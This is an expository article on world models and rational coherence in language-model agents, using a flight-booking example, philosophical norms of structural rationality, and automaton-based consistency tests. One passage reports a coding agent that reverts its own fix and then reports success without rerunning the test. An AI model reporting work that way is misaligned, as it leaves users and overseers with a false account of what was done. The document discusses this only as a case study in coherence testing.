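# Coherence and consistency of world models in language-model agents

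## Language-model agents and the idea of a world model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program can generate text of any length by repeatedly picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the network again. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. A surrounding program carries out the model's outputs as actions and returns the results as input.

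An agent that works over many steps needs some account of its surroundings, such as which files it has changed, which orders it has placed, and what a given command will do. Researchers call this a world model. Whether an agent has a world model, whether that model is coherent, and whether the agent acts according to it are separate questions.

### One turn of the loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary computer code that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs the tools and stores whatever has to last from one call to the next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the local environment and the user's request. The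 model responds with some intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, and then either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the call and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request.

Suppose a user asks an agent for two adjacent seats on Friday's flight from Edinburgh to Lisbon, one of them on the aisle. The agent has tools that list free seats, hold a seat, release a seat and pay. The model picks 12A and 12B and requests a hold on both, and the harness returns a confirmation. On the next pass, the model corrects its mistake, since in rows of three A is the window seat and B the middle. It releases both seats and holds 15B and 15C. The user then asks about luggage and a vegetarian meal, and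 about twenty tool calls later it is time to pay. By now the prompt contains one line confirming a hold on 12A and a later line confirming its release, but no single line lists the seats the agent currently holds.

The model has to work that out afresh at every call. As van Duijn and colleagues put it, a language model is a memory-less function from a prompt to an answer. Its parameters stay the same between calls, so any information it needs from earlier calls has to be in the prompt. Codex therefore resends the whole conversation with each call. Because prompts have a maximum length, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once it passes a set threshold. Bolin notes that part of this list is encrypted, so a user cannot simply read it to see what was kept. If the shortened history of the booking included the hold on row 12 but omitted its release, later calls would start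 from a false record.

### State, transition and world model

The standard vocabulary comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets it out for agents. The *state* of an environment is everything about it at one moment that bears on what can happen next. For the booking, that includes which seats are free, held or sold, and how long each hold lasts. The colour of the aircraft is no part of it. A *transition* is the change from one state to the next. In a single fixed environment it has the form

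sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

which means that the next state comes from a probability distribution that depends on the present state sₜ and the action aₜ. The distribution is there because the action rarely settles everything: other customers are booking too. Nor does the agent usually see the whole state. It receives an observation oₜ, such as a seat list that may be a minute old, and has to act on its history of observations and actions, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The growing prompt is a record of that history. A *policy* is a rule that turns the history and the task into probabilities for the next action.

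"World model" has no settled meaning. Zhu finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat its core as predicting the next state from the current state and an action, and contrast this with an agent, which selects actions. A slightly wider definition is useful for judging agents: a world model is whatever in an agent represents the current state of its environment (the agent holds 15B and 15C) and how actions change that state (releasing 15B lets somebody else take it).

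A model that predicts single steps well may still predict long sequences badly, because each error feeds into the next step. Chu and colleagues therefore reserve the word "simulator" for a model whose chained predictions stay usable over many steps, shift in the right direction when the actions change, and obey the rules of the domain. A simulation in which two people book the same seat fails the last condition, even if each step looks plausible.

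Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach, arguing that "the world is its own best model". An agent with tools can partly follow Brooks, for example by listing the seats again instead of remembering them. But listing the seats does not show what a payment will do, and when nobody can undo an action, the agent still has Craik's reason for using a model, which is to try the action out first.

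An agent's world model can be part of the same network that chooses its actions. The agent's transcript alternates between actions and results, so a network that learns to predict such transcripts token by token learns a policy by predicting the action tokens and part of a world model by predicting the result tokens. Zhu makes this point but cautions that a network can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action will do.

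### Where a world model might lie

An agent's world model could be stored in four places, the most obvious being the network itself. The network's *weights*, the numbers set during training, might encode general knowledge, such as that a hold lapses after a while. Its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt, might encode that 12A is free again. Researchers can't read either directly, so they train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the environment from the activations.

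The written reasoning is easier to inspect. A line such as "I now hold 15B and 15C" describes the current state in plain words, although the next action may not depend on it. The agent may also keep notes in a file or database that the harness stores outside the prompt and loads when needed. Notes can remain available after the history is shortened or the session ends, but they can become outdated. The agent may also consult an external simulator, a program that computes the next state from the present one. For instance, it could try a release on a copy of the booking system before making it in the real one.

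On this view, the world model can belong to the whole system even if the network lacks one. Van Duijn and colleagues compare this to a philosophical theory that counts a notebook a person reliably consults as part of that person's memory. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) counts a record as part of an agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. It describes the world models of current agents as fragments spread over prompts, weights, databases, tools and controlling code. This makes them hard to inspect and update, and it means the fragments can contradict each other. For example, the notes may still list 12A as held after its release appears in the reasoning. Anyone who calls an agent's world model coherent or incoherent therefore has to specify whether they mean that of the network alone or that of the network with its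 notes and tools.

### A weak claim and a strong one

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong sense in which a network can have a world model. A network has one in the weak sense if the state of the world can be read from its activations. The strong sense also requires that the network have one consistent model instead of many local fragments, that it use this model to produce its output, and that the model carry over to new situations.

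Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the weak claim an exact form. Let W be the world and α the process that turns it into input text. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the text into activations, and the second part, f₂, turns the activations into output. Let φ be a function that maps the world to a simplified description of it, M; for the booking, M could be a chart marking each seat free, held or sold. The activations contain the world model M if there is a function g such that

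φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, reading the chart off the activations gives the same result as reading it off the world, though in practice a good approximation is enough. The function g has to be simple, typically linear, because a complicated g could compute the chart itself, and we would wrongly conclude that the model represents it.

Two more conditions rule out trivial cases. No equally simple function may recover M from the raw input or from the output. The input condition is important for agents because their prompts contain many explicit reports about the environment. If the last tool call returned a complete seat list, finding that list in the activations is not very informative. It would be more informative to find the correct seat list there after a hold, a release and twenty unrelated calls.

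Even then, the network might not use the chart. Li and colleagues describe activations that split into two parts, one containing the chart and the other determining the output. Researchers can test for this with an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations. If they edit the activations so that the chart shows 12A as held, and the agent then tries to pay for 12A, the chart affects what the agent does. Under Li and colleagues' definition, correct behaviour alone does not show that a network has a world model, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table and contain nothing one would want to call a model of the game. Others in the field define world models by behaviour, and some disputes about whether a network has one result from this difference in definition.

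The demand for a single model is harder to meet. Quanta Magazine contrasts such a model with "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another, and uses the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and take it for a snake, a tree or a rope. A booking agent might follow one rule that a release message makes a seat free and another that the first seats to receive a hold are the ones to pay for. These rules don't conflict on most bookings, but when they do, incidental wording may determine which one the agent follows.

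Li and colleagues also define a *local* world model, one that explains a network's behaviour only for some subset of situations, and they speculate that general-purpose systems may have no more than this to find. If they are right, the useful question about an agent is which situations its local models cover and how it behaves at the limits of that coverage. Their criteria also leave out the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy all of them by representing the present state of the world without modelling how actions change it.

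### Coherence, consistency and accuracy

An agent has *coherence* when its representations, beliefs, aims and actions fit together, whether or not the beliefs are true. *Consistency* is one part of coherence, and means that the agent's answers, beliefs or intentions don't contradict each other. *Accuracy* is agreement with the facts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) also lists accuracy and coherence as separate requirements for something inside a model to count as a belief, and treats both as matters of degree.

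Only accuracy fails when the seat list is out of date. The agent treats seat 15C as free, plans around it and tries to hold it. These steps are consistent with one another, but another customer bought the seat a minute ago. Chu and colleagues warn that a learned simulator can likewise produce trajectories that are internally coherent but wrong about the world.

An agent can be incoherent even when its beliefs are all true and consistent with each other. For example, it might correctly record that it has released seat 12A, that the user needs an aisle seat and that 15C is an aisle seat, but then pay for 12A. Its action does not fit its beliefs and its aim. Norms of rationality are meant to describe this kind of fault.

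Consistency is part of coherence, so an inconsistent agent is not fully coherent, but consistency can fail when everything else is in order. For example, the agent's notes might contain a plan to put the user on the Friday morning flight and a plan for the user to collect a parcel in Edinburgh at noon that day. Each plan serves something the user asked for, and the agent is right about the flight time and the shop's opening hours, but the two plans cannot both succeed.

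An agent can change its answer without contradicting itself. "12A is ours" and "12A is free" can both be correct at different times. Upreti and colleagues hold that a system should keep to what it asserts unless new information changes the state. In their example, a coding agent changes `<` to `<=` to repair a failing test, runs the test, gets a different error, and edits the file again, which restores the original `<`. It then reports success without rerunning the test. Each step could look reasonable by itself, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing the second edit with the first.

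### Many authors, one model

One old reason to doubt that a language model would develop *global* coherence, meaning coherence across all tasks, wordings and occasions, is that it learns from text by many authors who disagree. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, examined this problem using a toy encyclopedia about a world of simple propositions, such as that cats are mammals. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. The three types contribute equally, and each article is unsigned and has a single author.

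Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train a small LSTM, an older network design than the one behind today's language models. The trained network produced articles that contradicted one another, as those in the encyclopedia did. But individually, 31% of them were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

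So many of the network's articles were internally coherent, but the articles contradicted one another, and the network's activations encoded whose beliefs it was expressing. Andreas concludes that we have no reason to expect a model trained on authors with incompatible beliefs to believe, as a whole, anything about a given proposition. The beliefs exist only for the individual author represented in the context. For an agent, the context includes its instructions, the wording of the request and everything it has written so far, and a change in any of these could change which author is represented.

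The analogy is limited because nothing in the toy world ever favours A over B, whereas an agent's tools return errors when its beliefs are wrong, and developers train models further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers. Herrmann and Levinstein also object to inferring what a system contains from what it was trained to do. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, much as humans evolved to track some truths even though natural selection favours reproduction. These replies show that global coherence is possible, but not that it is likely enough to assume without testing.

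### The order of testing

A tester would first decide whether to test the network or the whole system, and which standard of rationality to apply. Behavioural tests come next because they work on any system, including those whose weights are secret. The basic test is whether the agent treats a situation the same way when it reaches it by different routes, which automata theory makes precise for small worlds. However, van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent may answer correctly because it memorised test items, or incorrectly only because the answer format is awkward. If the weights are open, the tester can go on to use probes and then interventions; otherwise, the tester has to infer the agent's world model from its choices.

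After that, the agent should be tested in an environment whose state changes while it works, and then in one whose rules it has to discover. Only then should the tester examine stated probabilities, the fit between beliefs and decisions, and the role of written reasoning in action. An explicit world model, such as an external simulator, is a remedy to try once the tester knows what is wrong. The order matters because faults that the early tests would catch can look like faults that the later tests are meant to find. An agent that has lost track of the release may pay for 12A in keeping with its beliefs, and a tester who looked only at the payment would blame bad reasoning when the agent had actually failed to keep track of two seats.

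## Choosing a standard of rational coherence

A booking agent that pays for seat 12A after releasing it has acted irrationally only if the payment conflicts with its own beliefs and aims. To judge that, a tester needs a standard for how beliefs, intentions and actions should fit together.

Philosophers usually separate *structural* rationality, the coherence of an agent's attitudes with one another, from *substantive* rationality, which means responding correctly to reasons and evidence. An agent that decides an airline is bankrupt because of one anonymous forum post fails substantively. If it also believes that the airline is solvent, it fails structurally. We can recognize the structural failure without checking the airline's finances, because judging coherence doesn't require knowing the agent's situation or which of its attitudes has better support (*Structural Rationality*, Stanford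 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). Some philosophers want to reduce one kind of rationality to the other, but Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, argue that structural rationality is not a matter of responding to reasons of any kind.

Structural standards are attractive for testing because they need no answer key. But the tester has to know what the agent believes and intends, and a transcript shows only what the agent wrote and did.

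### Five requirements and one plan

Suppose the agent has seats 15B and 15C on hold and plans to buy them by entering two passport numbers and paying before the hold expires. B(p) means "the agent believes p", and I(x) means "the agent intends to do x". Each combination below violates one requirement without necessarily violating the others.

*Logical consistency* rules out beliefs that cannot all be true:

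B(p₁), B(p₂), …, B(pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are jointly inconsistent

The agent breaks this requirement if it believes that every hold ends after thirty minutes, that its hold began at 2:00, and that the hold is still valid at 2:45. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, so a tester who compared beliefs only in pairs would miss the inconsistency.

*Means-end coherence* rules out intending an end without intending what one believes necessary for it:

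I(E), B(E only if I(M)), not I(M)

Here the agent intends to buy the seats and believes that it will succeed only if it now intends to enter the passport numbers, but it has no such intention. Its beliefs may all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses a dentist to illustrate why the formula has I(M) inside the belief. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that pain is unavoidable without intending the pain, but she must intend to use her instruments. Timing matters too, because a new doctoral student needn't intend today to submit the final paperwork if she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. An agent that could pay by card or by voucher may also refuse to use the card, because it can still use the voucher. With these restrictions, real cases of means-end incoherence may be rare, and an agent that hasn't mentioned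 passport numbers by 2:05 has probably not violated the requirement.

*Consistency of intentions* rules out plans that the agent believes it cannot carry out together:

I(E), I(F), B(not both E and F)

The agent might intend to spend the last £300 of the budget on the seats and also on a hotel, knowing that the money covers only one. Those intentions would be incoherent, though it could want both without any fault. The philosopher Michael Bratman made this contrast central to his account of intention. On his account, desires can compete with each other, but an intention is part of a plan that the agent's other plans have to fit around.

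Bratman also argued for *stability*. A rational agent treats its existing plans as fixed unless something gives it cause to reopen them:

I(E) at t₁, not I(E) at t₂, with no new information and no other reason to reconsider

Suppose rows 15 and 20 are equally good and the agent chooses row 15. Five minutes later it releases row 15 and holds row 20, then switches back. Its beliefs and intentions may be consistent at each moment, so the fault appears only in a record of its choices over time. An agent with limited time has a practical reason to keep its decisions, because reconsidering every one at every step leaves less time to carry any of them out.

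*Enkrasia*, the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do, rules out

B(I ought to do x), not I(x)

The philosopher John Broome gave this requirement its modern form. The agent breaks the requirement if it believes that it ought to ask the user before paying for a non-refundable fare but doesn't intend to ask. This doesn't violate means-end coherence, because the agent can buy the seats without asking.

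Degrees of belief and preferences have their own coherence requirements. For example, degrees of belief must satisfy the axioms of probability, and an agent must not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

It is hard to say what all these requirements have in common. One proposal is that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed, where a belief succeeds by being true and an intention by leading to what the agent intends. This works well for inconsistent beliefs and clashing plans but badly for enkrasia, because "I ought to ask the user" can be true even if the agent never asks. In practice, an agent can break enkrasia and still complete every task, so a tester who looks only at completed tasks will not notice.

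### Adopting the means or giving up the end

Now suppose the agent intends to buy the seats and comes to believe that it can do so only by charging another customer's stored card. It doesn't intend to charge the card. What does rationality require of it? Philosophers give two answers, depending on where they place the word "requires" (R):

Narrow scope: if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then R[ I(M) ]

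Wide scope: R[ if I(E) and B(E only if I(M)), then I(M) ]

On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that intends to make the purchase and believes that charging the stranger's card is the only way to do so is required to intend to charge it. On the wide-scope reading, the agent is required only not to hold that end and belief without the intention. It can comply by intending to charge the card, giving up the purchase or revising its belief. The wide-scope reading does not imply that the agent must charge the card unless one adds a further principle that most philosophers in the debate reject.

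Defenders of wide scope, Broome among them, count this as its main advantage. If rational requirements give us reasons, the narrow-scope reading lets an agent create a reason to do something terrible by adopting a terrible end, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*. Defenders of narrow scope reply that some ways of becoming coherent are worse than others. Someone who believes he ought to ask permission, and drops this belief merely because he doesn't intend to ask, becomes coherent by rationalising. Wide-scopers usually answer with a separate rule against changing a belief because one lacks an intention. Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, argues that both camps are partly right, because moving from incoherence to coherence is always structurally rational, but in some cases it still matters how one gets there.

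Wide scope is the better default for judging agents. An agent that abandons the purchase after discovering what it would take is not incoherent, although a benchmark that counts only completed bookings will mark it as a failure. Even if the agent gave up because typing passport numbers was tedious, the user could fairly complain about the service but not about coherence. The narrow-scope objection is a reason to also record the order in which the agent's attitudes changed. If a transcript moves from "I ought to ask first" to "asking is unnecessary" with no new information in between, the agent looks like it is rationalising.

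Timing is a problem on either reading. People take time to make their attitudes coherent, and we don't call them irrational for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has a principled account of how long such a delay can last before it counts as irrational. An agent may likewise act on a belief several calls after writing it down. The tester can avoid the problem by looking at steps that the agent cannot undo. For example, if the agent pays for a non-refundable fare without asking, it is too late for it to ask first.

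### Is there any reason to be coherent?

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that we have any reason to be coherent as such. We normally adopt a belief because the evidence supports it, and an intention because the action seems worth doing. Fitting with our other beliefs doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. An agent can also easily restore coherence in the wrong way. The agent with inconsistent beliefs about its hold could become coherent by deciding that holds last an hour, but it would then lose the seats.

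Some philosophers reply by looking for a benefit that coherence always brings. Jonathan Way argues that incoherence wastes effort, because an agent that intends an end without intending the means keeps monitoring its progress towards something it won't achieve. Bratman argues that coherence is part of governing oneself, which we have reason to do. Any such reply has to cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that showing that a general disposition to coherence is useful would not show that there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion.

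Other philosophers hold that coherence is part of what makes something an agent, so no agent can opt out of it. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, tests this idea against the "shmagent", an imaginary creature much like an agent but without the features that supposedly bind agents to norms of coherence. If shmagents are possible, it is unclear why they should care about coherence. Humans may be unable to become shmagents, but engineers decide how language-model agents work, and some of these systems may already be shmagents.

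Kolodny himself thinks the requirements only seem to have authority. When we accuse people of incoherence, we point out that they have not made a change they already believe they have conclusive reason to make. This account fits enkrasia closely, but it fits the three beliefs about the hold less well, because an agent can have all three without any opinion about what it ought to believe.

Another possibility is that incoherent attitudes always include at least one that the agent's reasons don't support, and that this attitude is the real fault rather than the incoherence itself. The usual counterexamples involve options that are allowed but not required. Suppose the user lets the agent decide whether to upgrade the seats. The agent intends to upgrade, correctly believes that this requires using the user's loyalty points, and doesn't intend to use them. The user would be happy either to get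 the upgrade or to keep the points, so none of the three attitudes is a mistake on its own, but together they are incoherent.

Sylvan's doubt in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* is narrower. He accepts that there are structural requirements but denies that means-end coherence is one of them. Knocking before entering someone's room is what respecting their privacy consists in on that occasion, rather than a means of bringing that respect about. Whether or not this refutes the requirement of means-end coherence, it shows why testers should be careful in describing an agent's instructions. "Ask me before you pay" isn't obviously an outcome to bring about, and a tester who rewrites it as one may misjudge what the agent was supposed to do.

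A tester doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. Even if Kolodny is right, incoherence is informative, because an inconsistent set of beliefs contains at least one false belief, and an agent that never takes a step it rightly believes necessary for its goal won't achieve that goal. But his argument is a reason not to treat more coherence as an improvement in itself. Developers could train an agent to give matching answers and end up with one that is wrong in the same way every time, so a coherence score is of little use without an accuracy score.

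### How much coherence a limited agent owes

According to Wheeler's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for a conception of rationality suited to agents with limited cognitive powers. Simon wanted it to replace the perfect rationality that economists assumed. Philosophers have since argued that perfect consistency is too much to ask even of very capable agents.

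Any belief has endless trivial consequences. If 15B is on hold, for example, it follows that 15B is on hold or Lisbon is in Norway. Gilbert Harman observed in 1986 that nobody should clutter their mind with such consequences. So failing to believe something that follows from one's beliefs is not irrational in itself. Broome restricts the requirement to consequences that the agent cares about. An agent that is about to pay but hasn't worked out that its hold has expired has missed a consequence that matters to its task. Before calling a missed inference irrational, a tester should be able to say why the agent needed it.

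A second argument concerns how much computation it takes to check beliefs for consistency. A truth table for n independent beliefs has 2ⁿ rows. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), imagined a computer that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. In twenty billion years, it could finish the table for only 138 beliefs. Truth tables are a crude method, and modern programs handle many far larger sets, but no known method is fast in every case. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the same point about checking a large body of text, since even testing whether simple logical formulas can be true together is NP-complete. An agent with 1,000 notes would have to compare 499,500 pairs. Three notes can clash when no two of them do, so it would also have to check more than 166 million triples.

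Cherniak concluded that a rational agent has to find and remove some of its inconsistencies, but not all of them. Whether we judge an agent irrational should therefore depend on how hard the inconsistency was to find. A contradiction between two neighbouring lines of the agent's notes is strong evidence of a fault, but one that takes a long proof to uncover is hardly any evidence.

The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, goes further because its inconsistency is easy to see. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one, but she also writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain an error. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet the preface seems sensible. If the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

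David Christensen holds that the author's beliefs are inconsistent but rational, John MacFarlane sees a conflict between coherence and the evidence, and Alex Worsnip denies that the beliefs are even structurally irrational. All three views have the same practical implication for agents. An agent that keeps 300 notes and adds "some of these are probably out of date" is better placed than one that leaves the warning out, but an automatic consistency check would flag only the agent with the warning. A more revealing test is whether the agent acts on the warning, for instance by avoiding a plan that fails if any one of the 300 notes is wrong.

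Another response to inconsistency is to deny that an agent has a single body of beliefs. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never drew absurd conclusions from these beliefs, because he never used all three at once. On Lewis's account, his beliefs came in *fragments*, each consistent, and he used different fragments in different situations. Robert Stalnaker developed a similar picture in *Inquiry* (1984).

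Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can even help a thinker who sometimes picks up false beliefs, by keeping them from spreading to its other beliefs. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe an agent by a table that lists the information available to it for each purpose, since information can be available for one purpose and not another. For example, many people cannot name an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" does. It would be misleading to say simply that they know, or don't know, that there is such a word.

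This picture fits language models well. In Andreas's toy experiment, the context determined whose beliefs the network expressed, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that general-purpose systems may contain only local world models. If an agent calls a fare refundable when it discusses prices and non-refundable when it discusses cancellations, it may have two fragments that are each consistent. The agent's fault is then that it fails to combine them when a task needs both, such as when the user asks whether to buy now and cancel later.

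But a theory of fragmentation can fit any behaviour if it gives every question its own fragment, because no two answers then count as inconsistent. To explain an agent's behaviour, the theory must use far fewer fragments than there are questions, and the tester should be able to predict from some answers which fragment will produce the next one.

### Whether the norms apply to language models

All this assumes that the system has beliefs and intentions. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish an *irrational* system, which fails to meet norms that apply to it, from an *arational* one, to which the norms don't apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. Their argument about language models depends on what makes a state a belief. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, but not for imagination. If I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant,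 nothing is wrong with my imagining just because it's false, but if I believe it, my belief is defective.

A *pre-trained* model, which has only learned to predict text, has internal states that serve to predict text, and they can do this well or badly regardless of whether they are true. Hofweber and colleagues apply this even to a world model inside the network, because a false but simple world model would be acceptable if it predicted the text best. Pre-trained models also learn from text full of contradictions, so requiring them to be consistent would interfere with prediction. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models are generally arational.

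Developers then train most models further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, and the raters may reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this training can make truth a standard for the model's internal states, which then become beliefs. Since contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, the norm of consistency then applies. They concede that raters reward what they take to be true, which may not connect the model to the truth closely enough. The argument is somewhat stronger for agents, because errors returned by tools expose many false beliefs regardless of what a rater thinks.

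Even if the norms apply, inconsistency in a fine-tuned model is hard to interpret, because it might be a failure of rationality or faithful learning from inconsistent text. To separate the two, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models on data whose inconsistency researchers control. They cite related work in which such a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training data. They take this as largely favourable to the view that rational norms have some effect. The support seems weak, since a model that simply learned its data would show the same pattern. The same work found that current methods for changing a model's beliefs leave it far from the ideal of updating on evidence.

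Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a representation inside a language model counts as a belief. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Accuracy* applies to questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. *Coherence* includes giving the same verdict when someone rephrases a sentence. *Uniformity* means that the model represents truth the same way across subjects, so a method for reading its beliefs about cities also works for numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

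No single criterion is enough to show that a probe has found a model's representation of truth. Accuracy alone is too weak. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified statements as true or false with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had evidently picked up something other than truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent a property as "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein also cite some weak evidence that current models do not represent truth uniformly, since the direction that separates true from false statements differed even between closely related kinds of sentence.

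If coherence is part of what makes a state a belief, a thoroughly incoherent system has no beliefs, so it can't have irrational ones. A tester can call an agent irrational only if the agent is coherent enough to be usefully described as having beliefs but is incoherent in some particular respect.

*Interpretationism* leads to a similar result, starting from a system's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. They stress that this doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, so very simple creatures could qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

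Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone could establish what a language model believes, partly because the models they had in mind only produced text and did no long-term planning. Agents that work for hours, spend money and change files give an interpreter much more evidence. But the interpreter still has to choose between hypotheses. An agent that buys the more expensive seats may want the user to be comfortable, or may believe that the cheaper seats are gone.

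Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, object to treating language-model agents as normal agents. They list four features that these agents inherit from the underlying model: it keeps no state between calls, its output is partly random, small changes of wording can change its behaviour, and it interacts with the world only through text. As a result, they argue, it is hard to say which agent one is dealing with or whether it is the same one as before. This is a problem for any consistency test, because conflicting answers are a contradiction only if they come from the same agent. If the same prompt yields "refundable" on Monday and "non-refundable" on Tuesday, it is unclear whether one agent has contradicted itself or two agents have disagreed.

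The lack of state is the least worrying of the four when testers judge the whole system, because the harness keeps a record and feeds it back to the model. As Perrier and Bennett point out, the record is only more text, which someone can shorten or reorder. That makes it a possible source of error, but doesn't show that there is no agent. The randomness and the sensitivity to wording are more serious, and testers can measure both. Two contradictory statements in a single run with a shared history are good evidence that one agent is inconsistent. Contradictions between separate runs show a lack of global coherence, and testers should report them as such.

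In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare explaining the strange behaviour of capable models to an older problem in the social sciences, that of understanding strange behaviour in another culture and deciding whether it is ever right to call it irrational. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists developed, and they think these approaches also help to show when a non-rational explanation is better. A tester following this advice would look for beliefs and aims that make sense of the payment for 12A, and for faults in the harness that could have produced those beliefs and aims, before calling the payment irrational.

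### What a breach looks like

Each requirement has its own typical evidence, and each kind of evidence has innocent explanations that a tester should exclude first.

| Requirement | Observable evidence of a breach | Explanations to exclude first |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency of beliefs | Within one run, the agent asserts or relies on statements that cannot all be true, such as a thirty-minute hold made at 2:00 that is still good at 2:45 | The world changed between statements; the agent was quoting someone; the clash comes only from a general warning that some notes may be wrong |
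| Means-end coherence | The agent keeps pursuing the purchase, states that passport numbers are necessary, and lets the last chance to enter them pass | It gave up the purchase; it came to believe in another route; a tool call failed |
| Consistency of intentions | The agent commits the same £300 to the seats and to the hotel after stating that the money covers only one | One plan was a fallback; it expected a refund or a larger budget |
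| Stability of intentions | The agent switches back and forth between equally good rows without new information | The harness removed the earlier choice from the prompt; a new observation gave it a reason to reconsider |
| Enkrasia | The agent concludes that it ought to ask before paying, has the means to ask, and pays without asking | It was only repeating an instruction; it changed its mind for a stated reason; it sent the question but the harness failed to deliver it |

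## Testing whether a model treats the same situation the same way

A booking agent might hold seats 15B and 15C straight away, or it might first hold two seats in row 12, release them and then hold 15B and 15C. If the bookings are otherwise alike, exactly the same things can happen next in both cases. An agent with one consistent picture of the booking should therefore treat the two histories alike, and a tester can check whether it does without looking inside the network.

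### When two histories reach the same state

This check is easiest to make exact in a small world with fixed rules. A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) describes such a world with a finite set of states Q, a set of inputs Σ, a transition rule δ that gives the single next state for each state and input, a starting state q₀, and a set F of accepted states. Here F contains every state except a "reject" state. Any illegal input leads to the reject state, and no input leads out of it.

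In a simple example, a street runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D. A taxi starts at A and can drive one block east (E) or one block west (W), but it can't drive off either end. So δ(A, E) = B, while δ(A, W) is the reject state. The sequences E and EEW both bring the taxi to B.

Someone who knew only which sequences are legal could still work out that these two end at the same place. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are *equivalent* if, for every continuation x,

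s₁x is legal if and only if s₂x is legal

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a DFA can describe a set of legal sequences exactly when the possible histories fall into a finite number of groups of equivalent histories. The smallest such DFA has one state for each group, so two histories reach the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations.

### Why counting legal moves misleads

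Earlier tests of models that learned board games checked whether the model's top-ranked next move was legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model has recovered the whole deterministic finite automaton (DFA) if it identifies exactly the set of legal next moves after every legal history. But a model can choose a legal next move almost every time and still encode nothing about the state.

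Their example is *cumulative Connect-4*. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until the grid is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model could ignore the board and pick each column with probability 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can contain from 0 to 1,000 disks, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of states. In those states, the model's move is always legal.

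Looking a few moves further ahead may not help much. Vafa and colleagues show two boards with the same legal next moves, where the shortest continuation that is legal on only one board is four moves long. Some continuations are legal on both boards until the thirtieth move, which is legal on only one.

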